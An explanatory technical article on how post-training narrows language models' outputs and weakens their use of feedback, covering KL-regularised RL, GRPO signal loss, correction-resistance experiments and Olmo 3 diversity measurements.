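# Restoring responsiveness to feedback in trained models that have become self-reinforcing

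## What it means for a trained model to stop responding to feedback

Responsiveness to feedback is how much a language model's output improves when the model receives information about its earlier output. That information can be a user's remark that an answer is wrong, a software error message, or a score from a training program. Training can weaken this responsiveness by narrowing the range of answers a model gives or by making the model self-reinforcing. A self-reinforcing model's outputs determine its later training data or input, which strengthens its current behaviour whether or not that behaviour is correct.

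The narrowing is commonly called mode collapse. It is easy to miss because each answer may be good when read alone. The undated web page *Generative AI mode collapse* says that mode collapse persists partly because the default answers improve, while the loss of variety is visible only across a large body of output.

### Post-training and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and produces text by drawing tokens according to those probabilities. Its initial training, on a very large body of general text, produces a base model that can continue a text in many styles and from many points of view. Developers use post-training, which is all later training, to turn the base model into an assistant, a programmer or a solver of mathematical problems.

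Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given target responses. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that if each prompt has one fixed target, the ideal end state gives that target a probability of one and every alternative a probability of zero. SFT therefore also narrows a model if it runs long enough.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from responses it writes itself rather than from fixed targets. A scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward responses more probable. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, such as a set of unit tests, or from a second model trained to predict human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective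 as RLHF but trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Training on reward alone can move a model far from the fluent text it started with, so many RL recipes subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reward. To compute this divergence, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model, then average over the current model's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

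### Feedback in the prompt and feedback in training

In-context feedback is what the model reads in its prompt or conversation, without any change to its weights. Training feedback consists of rewards, preferences or target answers that change the weights. A model could respond to one and not the other. It might ignore a user's correction but still learn quickly from a new round of RL, or follow corrections in conversation while a further round of RL barely changes it. Evidence about how a model responds to one kind of feedback may therefore not apply to the other.

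Output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, is also distinct from responsiveness. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products by default and should switch when it learns that the user is vegan. An assistant that always offers the same beef stew has very low diversity on that prompt, but it is still fully responsive if it reliably offers the vegan a lentil stew. Dierking and colleagues use "in-context steerability" to mean following a perspective that the prompt specifies, and they note that a model can have a collapsed default without losing steerability, and vice versa. In their experiments, one-sided training caused both, but further training could restore much of the steerability while leaving the default mostly unchanged. High diversity doesn't guarantee responsiveness either, because a model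 can produce varied reasoning that has little to do with its task.

The two properties are still connected, mainly through training feedback. RL can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so once a model produces only one answer, there is no other answer to reinforce.

### How reward optimisation removes diversity

Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$, $r(y)$ for the reward, and $\beta$ for the inverse strength of the KL penalty, so that a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. For a given prompt, KL-regularised RL looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

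$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by the exponential of $\beta$ times the reward and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$, a constant, minus $\frac{1}{\beta}$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

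The total $Z$ cancels when one compares two responses, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))}.$$

Suppose that the starting model gives two answers equally often and that the reward of one is 0.3 higher. With $\beta = 10$, the odds become $e^{3}$, about 20 to 1, and the better-rewarded answer takes about 95 per cent of the probability. With the weaker penalty of $\beta = 20$, the odds are $e^{6}$, about 403 to 1, and its share is about 99.8 per cent, although the gap in reward is the same. Even if the 0.3 reflected only a mild preference among the people who rated the answers, the model now gives the preferred answer almost every time. Nothing in the objective favours variety for its own sake, because the reward scores each response without regard to the model's earlier ones.

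*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) draws the general conclusion that, under common settings, the objective's best solution tends to concentrate on a single mode, or cluster of similar answers. More computing power or a better algorithm only brings the model closer to that narrow solution. The paper uses β for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse of β here. At a penalty strength of 0.001, a commonly used value that corresponds to $\beta = 1000$ above, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as an equally supported rival.

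Collapse can also happen without a reward gap. If two correct answers both earn a reward of 1, the exponential factor equals one and the answers keep their starting ratio. For example, an answer that starts out nine times rarer than the other stays nine times rarer, however weak the penalty is.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number, in most cases the 1 that the base model already favoured. According to the formula, equal rewards should preserve the starting ratio, so unless the base model already chose 1 almost every time, something during training must have added to the collapse that the objective specifies.

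The proposed remedy changes the reward. Among the answers above a quality threshold, it takes the one most probable under the starting model as an anchor, and raises the reward of the rarer ones just enough to offset their lower starting probability. In the nine-to-one example with $\beta = 10$, the rarer answer needs an extra reward of $\frac{1}{10}\ln 9$, about 0.22, to end up equally likely. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 in nearly equal shares. The gain was less consistent on open-ended chat questions. One version of the method raised the average number of functionally distinct answers from 3.96 under ordinary RL to 4.62, but a measure of difference in meaning stayed below that of the base model. All of these experiments measured diversity and quality, and none put feedback on an earlier answer into the model's prompt.

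Papers differ in emphasis on how much the KL penalty is to blame for collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising expected reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the optimum. Both statements follow from the same formula. But a probability of one in $10^{43}$ is effectively zero for anyone who samples from the model, so in practice the surviving alternatives matter only if they appear in the samples used for training.

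### How lost diversity blocks training feedback

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method for reasoning tasks, the training signal depends explicitly on the model's own samples. The model writes a group of responses to each question, often eight. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*). Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

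When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not change the weights, even if the scoring program graded every response correctly. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL term remains in this case, if the training objective includes one.

The model reaches this point quickly in the two-answer example. If the favoured answer has probability $p$, a group of eight contains both answers with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$.

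| Stage | Probability of the favoured answer | Groups of eight with any signal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | about 99% |
| After RL with beta = 10 | about 95% | about 32% |
| After RL with beta = 20 | about 99.8% | about 2% |

If the developers now discover that the favoured answer is wrong and reverse the rewards, about 98 groups in 100 in the last row will still contain only the wrong answer. All eight responses in such a group receive the same low reward, so these groups don't change the model. The remaining groups do provide a strong signal. If one response in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with roughly −0.4 for each of the others. Correction at this stage is therefore possible, but slow and wasteful. With the odds that GX-Chen and colleagues calculated for a very weak penalty, the right answer would never appear in a group.

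Groups without signal are common in training. He and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and found that between 28 and 45 per cent of training batches gave no signal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports groups with equal rewards in 58.77 per cent of the 16,882 steps of one run. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in the run to 61.8 per cent late in the run. Lost diversity explains only part of this. A group also has equal rewards when all eight responses are correct, even if they reach the answer in different ways, so the share would also rise if the model learned to solve more problems in all eight attempts.

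He and colleagues add invented rewards, with no responses attached, when calculating the average and standard deviation of such groups. This cut the share of groups without signal to between 11 and 18 per cent and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. Under their formula, every real response in an all-wrong group gets a negative advantage, which pushes the model away from its present answers without indicating a better one. In an all-correct group, every real response gets a positive advantage, which makes the model favour even more strongly what it already produces.

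*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) links early narrowing more directly to later failure to learn. Aphale and Liu trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the same SFT data, then applied identical GRPO to each. Longer SFT raised the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent, but lowered its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over next tokens, from 0.227 to 0.120. After GRPO, the ranking reversed. The best Pass@10, the share of problems solved by at least one of ten independent attempts, was 0.806 for the briefly tuned model and 0.481 for the longest-tuned one. Before RL, all the copies could solve about nine problems in ten given 64 attempts, so longer SFT had not removed the knowledge needed to solve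 them.

Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to the vanishing signal. With groups of eight samples, most groups have equal rewards once the success rate falls below about 8.3 per cent, and the longest-tuned model's rate dropped from 8.5 per cent at step 50 to 2 per cent at step 200. The initial cause of the drop is less clear, since near-identical samples do not in themselves lower an average. The larger DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did not show the effect. After 5.8 passes its entropy was 0.185, lower than that of the best-performing Qwen copy, but GRPO still improved the model slightly. Its success rate before RL was at least 35 per cent, far above the threshold. Low entropy is therefore a warning sign, but the harm depends on whether the samples still include both successes and failures.

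### How to test responsiveness

A model that revises its answer after feedback may be reacting to the content of the feedback, to the request for another try, or just to having another turn. Experiments separate these causes by removing, replacing or corrupting the feedback, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how the answer changes.

The simplest test is to remove the feedback and see whether the model's actions change. *When Does Feedback Help?* (2026) applies this test to small learned policies (not language models) that choose electrical pulses for experiments on cells. On the original task, masking the cell's measured response changed none of 1,200 runs, because the policy had settled on one fixed sequence. On a redesigned task, the second pulse depended on the first measurement, but this improved predictions of new data only very slightly. The paper therefore treats whether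 feedback changes the action and whether that change improves the outcome as separate questions. Responsiveness as defined above requires both.

Replacing parts of the feedback can show which part has an effect. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied language models that call software tools. When a call fails, the call and its error message are normally recorded in the transcript, which the model reads before it acts again. Gumaan kept the call fixed, followed it with a failure message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement, and compared the log-probability of writing the same call again with its value before any attempt. A responsive model should become less likely to repeat a failed call. All six models tested, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, became more likely to repeat it. Among four candidate actions, the average probability of the failed call rose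 from 0.06 to 0.54.

Comparison with the neutral message shows that the models were mostly copying text already in the transcript. For the largest model, the log-probability rose by 13.91, of which 11.67 appeared when the call was followed by a neutral acknowledgement and another 2.24 came from the failure message. Averaged over the six models, the presence of the call's text accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. In a second test environment, where models repaired faulty programs, it accounted for practically all of it, and the error message had a slight opposite effect. All six models had already been through instruction tuning, so these figures cannot show whether post-training produced the tendency. Gumaan also warns against extending the trend to much larger models.

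*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) reports a cruder replacement test on larger systems. In its tasks, a group of tools that used to work stops working, and the model should switch to another group. Replacing the bare failure signal with an explicit message that the service was unavailable gave the models more to go on, but their scores for switching stayed almost the same (0.06 and 0.05 for gpt-5.5, 0.36 and 0.34 for deepseek-v4-pro). Each condition had only 4 to 16 runs.

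Corrupted feedback can test whether a model evaluates feedback or simply follows it. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions, then told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its correct answers, against 3 to 6 per cent after a neutral request to review them. It corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong answers. The resulting loss of accuracy grew from 3.7 percentage points after the initial SFT to 9.2 after two rounds of training on the model's own outputs. If responsiveness were measured by counting changed answers, this model would have scored highly, although it abandoned correct answers more often than it fixed wrong ones.

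A model can also change during feedback without responding to it. In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models received scores in conversation based on readings of their internal activity, and the readings drifted upward over the turns. They did so in much the same way when the scores rewarded the opposite state and when the scores were random.

By the same logic, a test of training feedback needs a control in which rewards do not depend on behaviour. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) sets out a design in which two copies of a model play a game, each answering A or B twice and then receiving a reward. One copy's rewards depend on its answers, while the other receives the same rewards in the same order whatever it answers. Both then learn a new game, and comparing how quickly they learn it indicates whether control over past rewards affects later responsiveness.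 Comparing them with further copies that go through no reward learning can show whether having control helps or lacking it harms.

### Prevention, repair and workaround

Remedies for lost responsiveness differ in when they act. Prevention changes the training so that the model stays responsive. For example, GX-Chen and colleagues altered the reward, with the aim of increasing diversity. Repair retrains a model that has already lost responsiveness. A workaround changes only the prompts or the sampling method, not the weights.

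Success at prevention is weak evidence that repair will work, because the damaged model may no longer produce the responses that the new training would have to reinforce. Aphale and Liu tried to rescue their longest-tuned model by adding a KL penalty to the later RL and, separately, by using label smoothing, which trains on targets that leave some probability for alternatives. Neither helped. The proof in *ExTra* gives a plausible reason why the KL penalty failed. Where rewards are equal, only the penalty still changes the model, and it moves the model toward its reference. If that reference is the checkpoint from which RL began, as it usually is, the penalty moves the model toward the collapsed distribution.

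Simple workarounds can be effective, but only to a degree. When Gumaan replaced the failed call in the transcript with a short description of what had gone wrong, 76 per cent of the increase in the call's log-probability disappeared. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt raised the rate of exact repeats by a factor of 2.6, since this returned the model to the context in which it had made the mistake. The successful rewrite did not change the model itself, which would go back to repeating failed calls if given an ordinary transcript.

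## Strong models given near-perfect feedback

Gumaan tested small models with brief failure messages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, gave much larger models far better feedback, written by a second model that could see the correct answer. These models corrected many of their errors but kept returning to some wrong answers.

### The feedback loop

The model under test, which Jiang and colleagues call the solver, first answers a question. If the answer is wrong, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, explains the error and how to proceed. It receives the question, the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. Its explanation can describe the correct steps but must not give the final answer, and a filter masks the answer if it appears anyway. The solver then tries again, using the question, its earlier answers and the feedback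 on each. The loop ends when the solver answers correctly or after ten rounds.

The solvers were three open-weight models from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was tested with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA) and two sets of multiplication problems, one in base 10 and one in base 16.

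The loop retries only wrong answers, so accuracy can't fall from one round to the next. This means the experiment can't show the harm that Aneesh and colleagues found, where a model abandoned correct answers after being told they were wrong. Extra attempts might also raise accuracy even if the feedback had no effect. To test how much the content of the feedback mattered, Jiang and colleagues also ran the Llama models telling them only that their answer was wrong.

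The content of the feedback mattered a great deal. With detailed feedback, Maverick reached 73.3 per cent on AIME and 96.5 per cent on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points higher than with the bare statement. Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1 points from the added detail, and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 26.7 points is eight problems, but all three models improved. These models are responsive to in-context feedback by the definition used here, but we still need to explain why they did not correct everything.

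### Where accuracy levelled off

Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then more slowly. Jiang and colleagues compare the final accuracy with a ceiling, the accuracy an ideal model would reach by making full use of the feedback. The ceiling is below 100 per cent where some of the feedback was faulty. After ten rounds, even the best models were still 15 to 25 per cent below this ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude solved nearly all the ordinary multiplication problems, but no model solved more than 20 per cent of those in base 16.

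The GPQA gap is small, but a model could close it without knowing any science. Each question has four options, so eliminating each rejected option would solve every question by the fourth attempt. Yet when Maverick was told only that its answer was wrong, about 14 per cent of the questions were still unsolved at the end. On the multiple-choice exams, Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options over many rounds. A model that does this fails to use even the simplest part of the feedback, that a particular answer is wrong.

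For the two versions of Claude, Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the cause of each unsolved problem from its records. The possible causes were resistance, meaning that the solver failed to apply clear and accurate feedback, a fault in the feedback, or something else. Two people checked 50 randomly chosen errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini in 96 per cent of cases. The table gives the share of unsolved problems that o4-mini attributed to resistance.

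| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Faulty feedback accounted for most of the rest, up to 30.8 per cent on MMLU Pro. Some of these percentages are probably based on very few problems. For instance, 85.7 per cent could be six problems out of seven.

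The resistance category is also broad. It includes both solvers that ignore a correction and solvers that accept it but can't carry out the arithmetic. The instructions to o4-mini offered a separate verdict for problems too complicated for the model, but the published breakdown doesn't list it.

In one of the paper's examples of resistance, the model may have been right and the benchmark's answer key wrong. Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. The feedback hinted at a different cereal without naming it, and Scout kept its answer. Histories of the Green Revolution usually start with Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico.

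### What might cause the resistance

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations and ruled out most of the obvious ones. Presenting the same history as a dialogue made only a marginal difference, so the layout of the prompt was not the cause. Longer calculations did not make Scout more resistant to feedback either. It initially got 2.2 per cent of five-digit multiplications and 0.9 per cent of six-digit ones right, and it improved more on the six-digit problems.

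Another possibility was that models resist correction on topics that appeared often in their training data. Jiang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for familiarity and found no consistent pattern for Llama 3.3 on PopQA. They then measured familiarity more directly, by asking Llama 3.3 each question 100 times and counting the correct answers, but again found no consistent pattern across tasks. Feedback did greatly improve accuracy on the questions that the model solved least often. Over the loop, accuracy rose from 5.0 to 73.1 per cent on the 360 hardest multiplication problems and from 3.4 to 81.0 per cent on the 58 hardest GPQA questions.

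Flawed questions, such as ambiguous ones or ones with wrong answer keys, probably don't explain most of the failures. If they did, different models should fail on the same questions, and mostly they did not. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed only two. On MMLU Pro, all three failed 30 of 163. The overlap was proportionally largest on AIME, at 5 of 14, so a few problems there may have been too hard for all three.

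Asking the solvers about the feedback did not help predict what they would do. When asked whether they understood it, they said yes in more than 95 per cent of cases, and they were just as ready to say that they would update their view of the problem. Scout, for example, was asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2, because the boundary between the two regions cuts each quarter of the rectangle into two equal parts. Scout assumed that the region was a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4. The feedback explained that the boundaries were generally slanted lines. When asked what had changed in its understanding, Scout repeated this point correctly, then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

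The one factor that did predict resistance was confidence, measured by semantic entropy. To calculate it, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses from the model, grouped them by final answer and estimated the probability $P(C_i)$ of each group $C_i$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i).$$

Entropy is zero if all 50 responses give the same answer, and about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if they split evenly between two answers. Jiang and colleagues compared entropy with the improvement rate, which is the rise in accuracy divided by the share of questions the model initially got wrong. In Llama 3.3 and Scout, the improvement rate was close to zero where entropy was low and between 0.4 and 0.8 where it was high. Jiang and colleagues summarise this by saying that answers given with high confidence remain resistant to correction.

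This does not yet identify a cause. The prompt for the 50 responses already contained the feedback, so a model that reads the correction and gives the same wrong answer 50 times will have low entropy. Low entropy is therefore partly a sign of resistance rather than an explanation for it. A different measure of confidence, the average probability of the tokens in the model's first answer, predicted whether that answer was right but predicted poorly how much the model would improve. Jiang and colleagues say they have no definitive account of the mechanism.

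The results also don't show whether post-training produced the resistance, because every solver had already been instruction-tuned and none was compared with the same model before that stage. The formula for KL-regularised RL predicts a narrow set of answers, but a model could also have firmly learned a wrong fact during its initial training. The later work on repeated answers after single-turn RL bears more directly on this question.

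### Rejecting answers already given

If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, one workaround is to raise its sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable next token, and higher temperatures make other tokens more likely. The Llama models and the ordinary version of Claude ran at zero in the main experiment, which could have encouraged repetition. But Claude with extended thinking ran at a temperature of 1, and its accuracy levelled off too.

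Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature by 0.15 in each round for Scout and Maverick. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved, because most of the new answers were also wrong. They then combined the rising temperature with a filter. In each round the model produced 25 answers, the filter removed any it had given in earlier rounds, and the researchers picked one of the rest at random as the next attempt. If none remained, they picked from the original 25.

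The filter brought clear gains over the rising temperature alone on AIME, TriviaQA, GPQA and MMLU Pro. The gains varied in size, and the paper shows them in a chart without giving figures. Accuracy remained below the ceiling on all four tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the filter rules out options that the model failed to rule out itself, so a higher score there doesn't mean that the model made better use of the explanation.

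The filter also depends on diversity, which a collapsed model lacks. If each sample has probability $q$ of containing an untried answer, the chance that at least one of 25 samples contains one is $1-(1-q)^{25}$. That is about 93 per cent when $q$ is 10 per cent, 40 per cent when $q$ is 2 per cent and 5 per cent when $q$ is 0.2 per cent. Any new answer may also be wrong.

*'Neural howlround' in large language models* proposes another correction at inference, which would reduce the influence of inputs that have come to dominate a model's responses, but the abstract reports no test of it. Jiang and colleagues think the most promising next step is to train solvers to use feedback, but they lacked the resources to try this on models of this size.

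### Revisions with and without user feedback

Every retry in Jiang and colleagues' loop came with feedback, even if only that the answer was wrong, so there was no comparison without feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) added that comparison by asking a model to revise the same flawed response twice, once with a user's feedback and once without. They tested two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

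The first part of the study used 500 difficult user requests, mainly about software and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash made four flawed versions of each answer, giving 2,000 cases. One version swapped cause and effect, one left out a vital detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. For each case, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual user comment explaining how to fix the error. The second part used 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the issue.

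The last column of the table is the improvement rate as defined above, calculated from the figures that Don-Yehiya and colleagues report.

| Data | Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 0.68 |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 0.62 |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 0.63 |
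| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 0.36 |

Feedback helped in every setting, and the small model, Qwen3-8B, gained the most percentage points. (The paper's text also gives 42.7 and 77.9 per cent for this model on planted errors, which would make its gain slightly larger.) But the small model had far more left to fix. As a share of what was left to fix, the two models' gains were about equal on planted errors, and Gemini's was much larger on real conversations. So the small model's larger gain in percentage points is not evidence that small models are more responsive.

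Vaguer comments helped less. Qwen3-8B fixed 65.9 per cent of planted errors when the comment named the problem but not the solution, and 59.5 per cent when it said only that something was wrong. Gemini fixed 92.8 and 89.7 per cent, respectively. In one breakdown, Gemini fixed 79.6 per cent of swapped causes and effects when told only that something was wrong, compared with 84.8 per cent without any feedback.

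The figures for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. Human annotators agreed well with the judge on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but kappa was only 0.24 on real conversations. The judge also assessed whether a revision addressed the user's comment, not whether the comment was right, which favours revisions written in response to the comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed comments that reflected one person's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, so their results do not cover the steerability that Dierking and colleagues measured. Like the Feedback Friction experiments, the study used only finished models, so it can't show what post-training did to them.

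With planted errors, the comment gave the solution, whereas Jiang and colleagues had taken care to hide it. Qwen3-8B still failed to fix 19 per cent of the errors, and Gemini about 4 per cent. So these models sometimes fail to use feedback even when they have nothing left to work out.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of the two revisions without showing it the comment. For Gemini's revisions of planted errors, it chose the one written without feedback in 37.8 per cent of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2 per cent, and called the rest ties. Either preference can be legitimate when both revisions fix the error. But in the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed it, the judge chose that revision just 54.6 per cent of the time. In the equivalent cases from real conversations, it did so 34 per cent of the time. Revisions made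 without feedback contained more changes of style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge was biased towards these changes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues say this bias explains why earlier work, which used a reward model to compare such revisions, found user feedback unhelpful. The bias could also affect training feedback. If a similar judge supplied the rewards for RL, a polished response that ignored the user's correction would often get a higher reward than a plainer one that followed it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they did not train any models to check.

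## Loss of output diversity in Olmo 3, and annotated training data as a remedy

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, lets researchers compare post-training stages directly, because its developers released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each stage. Experiments on finished models alone, such as those of Jiang and colleagues, can't show how much of a model's rigidity comes from post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the output diversity of 13 of the Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters.

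### Three lineages from one base model

The checkpoints are the base model and 12 descendants, which belong to three lineages called Think, Instruct and RL-Zero.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their developers trained them first with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and finally with RL using rewards from automatic checks.

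Instruct models answer directly. They were trained with the same three methods, but on different data. Their SFT examples came from more sources, including several versions of GPT, and contained no reasoning traces. Their SFT also started from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model.

The developers trained the RL-Zero models by applying RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. They trained separate variants for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks.

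Karouzos and colleagues gave the models prompts from 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. Each model answered each prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6, and the researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. The models received no feedback on their answers, so the study measures diversity and accuracy but not responsiveness.

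### Four measures of diversity

The first metric, EAD, measures variety in wording. It counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers and corrects for length by dividing by the number expected from random draws.

The main measure concerns meaning. A neural network called SBERT turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For $K$ answers with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

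$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

It is close to zero when all the answers mean the same thing.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the $K \times K$ matrix of cosines divided by $K$. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and eight copies of one answer plus eight of an unrelated one score 2. The score is computed from the same SBERT vectors as the semantic measure, so it isn't an independent check on it.

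The last measure uses a classifier to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradiction outweighs agreement.

### When each lineage lost its diversity

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

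| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the effective number was only 1.3 out of 16 answers.

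On the story-writing task, the Think lineage's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a measure of wording alone would not have detected the loss. The individual stories did improve. A language model acting as judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different timing to the training data. Two related teachers write in similar ways, so a model that imitates them closely becomes as narrow as they are, and DPO then has little variety left to remove. The Instruct model kept more variety after SFT and lost it at DPO. This explanation is plausible, but the released checkpoints aren't a controlled experiment, because the two SFT stages differed in their starting point and the kind of answer they taught as well as in the number of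 sources. Broader data also made little difference to the final level of diversity, which was almost the same in both lineages.

SFT in the Instruct lineage started from a model that had already lost 62 per cent of its semantic diversity, and it unintentionally restored a median of 40 per cent of what was missing. The recovery was very uneven. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, semantic diversity rose from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, it fell from 0.160 to 0.129. Some of the regained variety may be wrong answers. DPO and RL then brought the TruthfulQA figure back down to 0.115.

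RL-Zero avoided most of the loss of diversity even though it was trained without a KL penalty, and the optimum of KL-regularised RL becomes narrower as the penalty weakens. Its training probably never came near that optimum. Its variants answered only 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct, so RL-Zero also missed much of the benefit of post-training. The type of reward also affected diversity. The variant for instruction following kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, while one trained to pass programming tests kept 88 per cent.

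### Fewer errors and narrower correct answers

A fall in diversity is not always harmful. A model can be wrong in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give more similar answers, even if its correct answers are as varied as before. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones.

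Suppose diversity falls from 0.40 to 0.20 among all answers and from 0.30 to 0.20 among the correct ones. The drop among correct answers is 0.10, half the overall drop of 0.20. So half of the lost diversity comes from a narrower range of correct answers, and the other half comes from the removal of errors.

The genuine share was 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format and length, and between 57 and 64 per cent on mathematics. On the two programming benchmarks, it was 38 per cent for MBPP and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval.

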